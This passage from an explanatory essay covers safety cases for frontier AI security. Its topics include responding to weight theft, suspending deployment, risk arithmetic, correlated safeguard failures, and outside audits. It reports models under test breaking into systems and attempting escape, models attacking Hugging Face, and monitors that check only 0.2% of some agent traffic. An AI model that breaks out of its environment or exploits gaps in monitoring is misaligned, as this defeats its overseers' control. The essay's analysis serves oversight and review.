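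| Hour 20 | Traffic records show that about one terabyte of disguised data left over nine days. |
| Hour 24 | The chief executive decides to treat the model as stolen and informs the government. |
| Day 2 | The developer warns cloud providers, other AI developers and the companies that build on the model. |
| Day 7 | An outside team fails to repeat the theft. Transfers of newer models resume. |
| Day 14 | The developer finishes testing a copy without refusals to learn what the thief could do with it. |
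| Day 30 | The risk owner signs a safety case that assumes a criminal group has the model. |

One terabyte is half of this model, or all of it if the thief compressed the file. The investigators may never find out which, so the chief executive has to act before anyone can confirm the theft. Legal deadlines for reporting the incident may also pass before the investigation ends.

O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes let an intruder continue so they can learn who it is and what they want. Here the risk outweighs the benefit, because in the earlier example of an upload limit, an intruder could extract a compressed copy of the model in 1.3 days and so might take most of it during a single day of observation.

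The content of a warning should depend on what the model can do. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly. If it is good at hacking, the developer could use its own copy to find flaws in widely used software and report them to the software's makers before the thief exploits them. Companies that run agents on the model need to know that the thief can now practise attacks on it privately and without limit. Replacing the hosted model with one trained differently might make those attacks less effective.

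The incident stays open for as long as the model remains dangerous, because someone has to keep looking for copies on sale or online.

### When to suspend deployment

A developer should suspend deployment after a breach if the breach defeats a claim that the top claim depends on, suspension would reduce the risk, and no smaller step would restore the top claim. In the inbox example, withdrawing one tool was enough. If someone has altered the output filter on a model that can explain how to make weapons, the developer should stop serving the model and resume only after restoring and checking the filter.

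If a model's weights are stolen, switching off the hosted model does nothing about the stolen copy. Switching it off makes sense if the intruder may still be on the servers, or if attacks developed on the copy would work against agents that control something dangerous. Otherwise, users lose the service for little gain in safety. Pausing the next model may matter more, since putting its weights on a compromised system would give the intruder a chance to steal a more capable model.

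Suspending a model can also do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths, and they want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks beforehand. A developer could keep serving selected safety-critical customers, return them to an older model, or have them switch to ordinary software or human staff.

Each fallback has a weakness. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. An older model may be easier to hijack, as Opus 4.8 was when it answered in place of Fable 5.1. Humans can take over only if the customer still employs enough people who know how to do the work. Customers should rehearse switching to a fallback, and their contracts should allow the developer to suspend the service without notice.

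Suspending a model is more disruptive once people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on them. Delaying a release disrupts users even less. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed a release in November to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

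After the break-ins by models under test, Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments. It resumed most of the training after building a classifier to detect escape attempts, but kept some environments closed until a person could review them. These are good examples of restart conditions, but because the pauses affected internal work, they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a pause cut off paying customers. Developers can also react too slowly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face.

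### Safety cases that update with measurements

A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements that continue after release. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli, and notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, requires such measurements. Each measurement, called a safety performance indicator, has a threshold, and crossing it casts doubt on a particular claim. In the filter example, the indicator could be the number of harmful test requests that get an answer, with a threshold of one.

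Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed a system of this kind for frontier AI. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it, software helps people revise the case as the state of the system changes, and the demonstration uses a safety case about cyber risk. Lee and colleagues add a pattern for updates, whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports it with four things:

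- a controlled process for making and reversing changes
- tests that find no statistically significant decline from the previous version
- indicators that stay within limits set beforehand
- a record of who approved the revised case.

A small test can miss a real decline in the model's resistance to hijacking, and small declines over ten updates could add up to a large one. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one in the original safety case.

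Some researchers go further and calculate how much confidence a claim deserves as results arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this with a form of logic that keeps disbelief separate from uncertainty. In its usual form, r successes and s failures give:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

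If the filter blocks 998 test requests in a row, which takes about a week at one every ten minutes, belief is 0.998. If the next request gets through, belief falls only to 0.997, even though someone may have just switched the filter off. The paper gives up exact agreement with standard probability calculations to make confidence respond faster to safety-relevant events. For a security claim, a single failure should usually trigger an investigation, whatever the calculated confidence.

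There is little evidence that dynamic cases work against attackers. The subjective logic paper uses a simulation of software that detects construction cones, and the case study by Lee and colleagues applies a different pattern to a system that evaluates government tenders. Quiet theft of the weights may not change any indicator, and an intruder may be able to falsify the measurements. Developers also have to reopen the case when new information comes from outside the system, such as the weaknesses announced in December, which no indicator on their servers would have revealed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, lists new laws, standards and best practices among the triggers.

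### How periodic risk reports compare

Anthropic updates its Risk Reports much less often. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August but assessed the situation as of 15 July. In those 30 days, Anthropic released Opus 5 and disclosed the break-ins that occurred during outside tests. Thezvi comments that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

A report can include some events from after its coverage date. Rud.is attributes much of the August report's focus on hacking to an incident in AISI's tests in late July. But a reader can't assume that the overall risk ratings account for everything that happened after that date.

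The gap grows between reports. If reports appear every six months and each covers events up to a month before publication, the latest one will rely on evidence seven months old when the next one appears. Outside review takes longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review is useful for judging the company's methods, but it came too late to affect decisions about those models over the summer.

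Developers can narrow the gap in two ways. One is to issue updates between reports on the risks of individual models, as Anthropic's policy, revised in May 2026, provides. The other is to state in a report when its argument extends to a later model. In its pilot risk report, which focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions for covering future models and found that Opus 4.1 met them. For security, those conditions would have to cover both the model's abilities and its surroundings, including who can access the weights, which components have changed and how capable the likely attackers have become.

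## Judging the finished case

A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence in a finished safety case supports its top claim, often within a few weeks and without having worked on the system. A good first check is to add up the risks, including any that the writer left out.

### Adding theft to the sum

Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe is below 1% a year. The developer estimates that jailbreaks contribute 0.2%, so the model passes comfortably.

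That estimate omits theft. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a 20% chance that a theft leads to catastrophic misuse, the total is:

0.2% + (5% × 20%) = 1.2%

The model now fails. Theft accounts for five-sixths of the risk, so even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would reduce the total to 1%, which is not below the limit.

Both theft figures are hard to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows the total yearly risk for other values.

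| Chance of theft per year | 5% chance of catastrophe after theft | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.45% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 10.2% |

The model passes in four of the nine combinations. Nobody has confirmed a break-in that stole a frontier model's weights, so nobody has the data to choose between the combinations. A developer that wanted to pass could use a figure of 1% for theft and defend it about as well as 5%.

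A yearly limit can also hide risk that builds up, because a stolen copy stays dangerous. Suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year, and each year that a thief holds a copy carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk in the first year is 0.45%. By the fourth year, the chance that somebody has a copy is 19%, and the total risk reaches about 1.1%. The model passes for three years and then fails, even though its defences have not weakened. A reviewer should ask for the risk over the whole period in which the model could do harm.

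### Whether the numbers can be defended

Anthropic published estimates of this kind in its August 2026 risk report, for attacks with new kinds of biological weapon. As thezvi summarises them, there are three steps:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make such a weapon
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases it, deliberately or by accident.

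Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group, a 400-fold range. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as a high estimate of the overall risk, and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. The same calculation for ten groups would give roughly those high and low estimates.

Thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and points out that Anthropic itself considers the first step likely to be happening already. The low input and Anthropic's view conflict less than they seem to, because if ten groups each have a 10% chance of trying, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. But that result depends on the number of groups, which the reader has to guess.

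Publishing the steps was still worthwhile, because a critic can dispute a particular number much more easily than a rating of "low". thezvi notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk seem to have no strict definition. Rough probabilities can show which risks matter most, but they can't support a pass by a narrow margin.

A reviewer can often learn more by working backwards from the limit. In the first example, theft may add at most 0.8% a year to the risk of catastrophe. If a theft has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of theft has to stay below 4% a year. If the developer expects 20 serious attempts a year, its defences have to stop each one about 99.8% of the time. A single failed break-in by a hired team is far too little evidence of this, because defences that stop only 90% of attempts would usually pass the same test. The developer has to produce much better evidence,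 reduce the harm a thief could do, or accept the risk openly.

The reviewer can also replace the probability with a measurable threshold. For example, the developer might commit in advance that once a model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, an outside team with $1 million and four months must have tried and failed to copy a decoy file. Passing wouldn't prove the risk is below 1%, but everyone could see whether the developer had passed.

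Few companies have made commitments this precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. They wanted each framework to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection, including protection against theft ("containment"). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

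The companies did particularly badly on the part of the rating that covers such thresholds. The median there was 17%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

These scores describe what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper led by one of the raters. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But the main finding still matters to a reviewer, who will often have to ask the developer for a measurable threshold because its framework doesn't contain one.

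### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose an output filter and an account monitor each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%). Now add a 2% chance that a single compromise, such as a stolen administrator's password, disables both:

2% + (98% × 0.25%) ≈ 2.2%

The true risk is about nine times the first estimate. Halving each safeguard's own failure rate would barely reduce it, to about 2.1%, whereas halving the chance of the shared compromise would reduce it to about 1.2%. A reviewer should therefore spend less time on how good each safeguard is and more on what the safeguards have in common.

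Anthropic disclosed a real example in August 2026, a gap in its contractor filters. According to The Next Web, a single flag meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught. A reviewer who assumed that the filters and the log each failed 5% of the time, and multiplied the two rates, would have calculated a 0.25% chance that a harmful request got through unrecorded, when the correct figure for the affected traffic was 100% for eleven months.

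An empty log can mean that nobody has asked for anything harmful or that nobody is recording requests. To tell the two apart, a tester has to send a known harmful request through every route to the model and check that the filter blocks it and the log records it. The regular test requests in the earlier filter case would not have revealed a lack of logging on other routes if the developer had sent them only through the public service.

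The gap also contradicted Anthropic's claim about who could use the model without filters. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted the users it exempted, checking their organisations and security practices. In practice, about 50,000 contractors were exempt, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic now says that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even its less capable class of attacker. It published its February 2026 risk report while the contractors were still exempt, and later said that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

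The transcripts did survive, because the flag didn't delete them. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to try to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This evidence is decent but weakest where an attacker would most likely have hidden. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got one of those testing jobs. If ten of the 378 transcripts had concealed real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading all 378 would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size.

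Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A reviewer should make the same adjustment for any developer, because a safeguard may be off on a route that nobody has tested.

### Signs of a weak case

Four faults are common enough to look for in every case.

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
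|---|---|---|
| The writer excludes an attacker and then forgets about them | The attacker appears in the scope but not in the residual risk | The overall rating with that attacker included |
| Lists of controls stand in for tests | The case names or counts controls but gives no results | The original test reports, and how much each control covers |
| Redactions hide the caveats | The public conclusion is firmer than the visible evidence | A named outsider who has read the caveats and will say whether the claim survives them |
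| No finding could overturn the claim | Incidents change the wording but never the conclusion | A result, fixed in advance, that would make the developer withdraw the claim |

Excluding an attacker can change the result without anyone noticing. Suppose states account for four percentage points of the 5% chance of theft. A case that covers only criminals would put the total risk at 0.4% and pass. The developer may be open about the exclusion, as Anthropic is when it says its protections don't cover states, but the total risk is still 1.2%. A case can also leave out a whole subject. Rud.is observes that offensive hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold in Anthropic's August report, although hacking incidents changed the report's conclusions more than anything else did.

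In 2025, Anthropic described its protection of model weights as "more than 100 different security controls". That count is weak evidence of security, because one well-tested control may protect the weights better than 50 untested ones. Anthropic's August report is more useful on how the company monitors its own agents, because it states how much activity is checked. According to rud.is, one monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the second category. If an agent made 100 requests there, the chance that the monitor would check at least one of them would be about 18%.

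A second stage then removes false alarms. Thezvi reports that it cuts their number by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the whole system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. If a list of controls included only the word "monitoring", a reviewer would not learn these details.

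*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) illustrates a missing caveat by comparing the public and private versions of one Anthropic statement. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. The public version therefore omitted the most important caveat, that the speed-up might have passed the company's early-warning threshold of two.

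The last fault is the hardest to spot because a developer can look cautious while committing it. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic sensibly raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low", but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If Anthropic can keep those arguments unchanged after several real break-ins, a reviewer should ask what evidence would refute them.

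Reviewers also need to question changes to a threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, since a threshold low enough for a search engine to meet would be useless. A reviewer can ask the developer to apply both wordings and explain any difference in the result.

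### Reviewing secret evidence

Much of the evidence about theft has to stay secret, so most readers will depend on someone else's account of it. Anthropic said it redacted its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to remove text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose public benefit didn't justify releasing it. A reviewer should ask which reason applies to each cut. A developer can usually disclose the result of a security test without revealing how to repeat the attack, and commercial secrecy is a weak reason to hide a failed test.

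Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit can give:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives them more access to private information and has them examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
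- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A claim about theft probably needs at least AAL-2, because theft depends on staff, servers and suppliers as much as on any one model. But neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors, so the case should state which level its outside review reached.

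Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to show auditors sensitive material. A few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise what is too sensitive to share. The company's board would receive the full audit report and the public a redacted one. These ideas are sensible, and financial auditors and penetration testers already work under similar rules. Some of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that evaluate AI companies and might gain work from the proposal, so its treatment of independence deserves close scrutiny. Under the proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

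The nonprofit METR has done several reviews with access to Anthropic's private material. For its review of the company's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal team, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full version and judged the redactions against four criteria. When it assessed the automated-research section of the February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see what METR had objected to before Anthropic made corrections.

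The terms of a reviewer's access matter as much as the amount. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers can trust a favourable review written under such terms only because the reviewers disclosed the terms. A company with the power to block publication could suppress unfavourable reviews and let the public see only a favourable one.

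METR negotiated better terms for a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The reviewers could disclose this because they had kept the right to report any redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material.

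Reviewers should insist on at least that right, but it doesn't replace the evidence. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second reviewer with the same access would help, especially one who started out more sceptical or more sympathetic than the first.

None of these reviews was about weight theft. An outside reviewer could publish a short statement on the claim that criminal groups can't copy the weights. The reviewer might report that ten testers tried for four months, that the reviewer read the testers' original report, that two weaknesses remain unfixed but neither would let such a group reach the weights, and that the finding expires in six months. These details would be of little help to a thief, and a decision-maker would learn far more from them than from a list of controls with the caveats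 redacted.

Governments have their own evaluators, including AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. These evaluators can draw on classified intelligence about who is trying to steal weights, which few private auditors will see. AISI is also very good at attacking models, and Thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August report that AISI finds new jailbreaks much better than the company's other methods do. Breaking into a company's servers takes different skills, though, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a government team that tested the model also tested the protection of its weights. Timing can also be a problem, as when Anthropic published its August report before it had reviewed the transcripts of AISI's most worrying tests.

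Anthropic also tried using AI as a reviewer, giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code and asking whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or left out anything. In 24 minutes, Claude found that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. An AI reviewer can read far more secret material than a visiting human and needn't retain any of it. But its objections are more useful than its approval, because it may share the faults of the models it is judging.

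### Who can refuse a weak case

A reviewer's findings matter most when somebody has the power to act on them. The FDA can keep a new medical device off the market until its manufacturer fixes the application. No US agency has an equivalent process for AI models, although the government has shown that it can force a model off the market.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

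| Who | What they can do about a weak case | Standard they apply |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, for devices | Refuse to let the product on the market | A statute and detailed public guidance |
| US voluntary framework | Examine the model before release, if the developer agrees | Not public |
| US Commerce Department | Force a withdrawal through export controls | Export law, which doesn't ask for a safety case |
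| California | Fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework | Whatever the developer wrote |
| European Commission | Ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing | The AI Act |

The export-control action was at least as forceful as anything the FDA does, but a case writer can learn much less from it. A device manufacturer can read the FDA's guidance, find out what its application lacks and try again. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so an AI developer can't know what would satisfy it. The California approach has a different weakness, because developers can lower their risk of a violation by promising less. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

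Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) endorses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lawmakers would then see evidence that the public can't, but a subpoena wouldn't give them the power to stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues found that many companies' frameworks don't say who makes the final decision or who can veto it, and that seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Before starting, a reviewer should find out who will receive the findings and whether that person can delay the release. If that person can't, the review is advisory, and the safety case shouldn't describe it as approval.

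Even a strong power to refuse release may come too late to prevent weight theft, because when a government examines a model 30 days before release, the weights may already have been on the developer's servers for months. Someone has to be able to refuse the security case before the developer trains the model.
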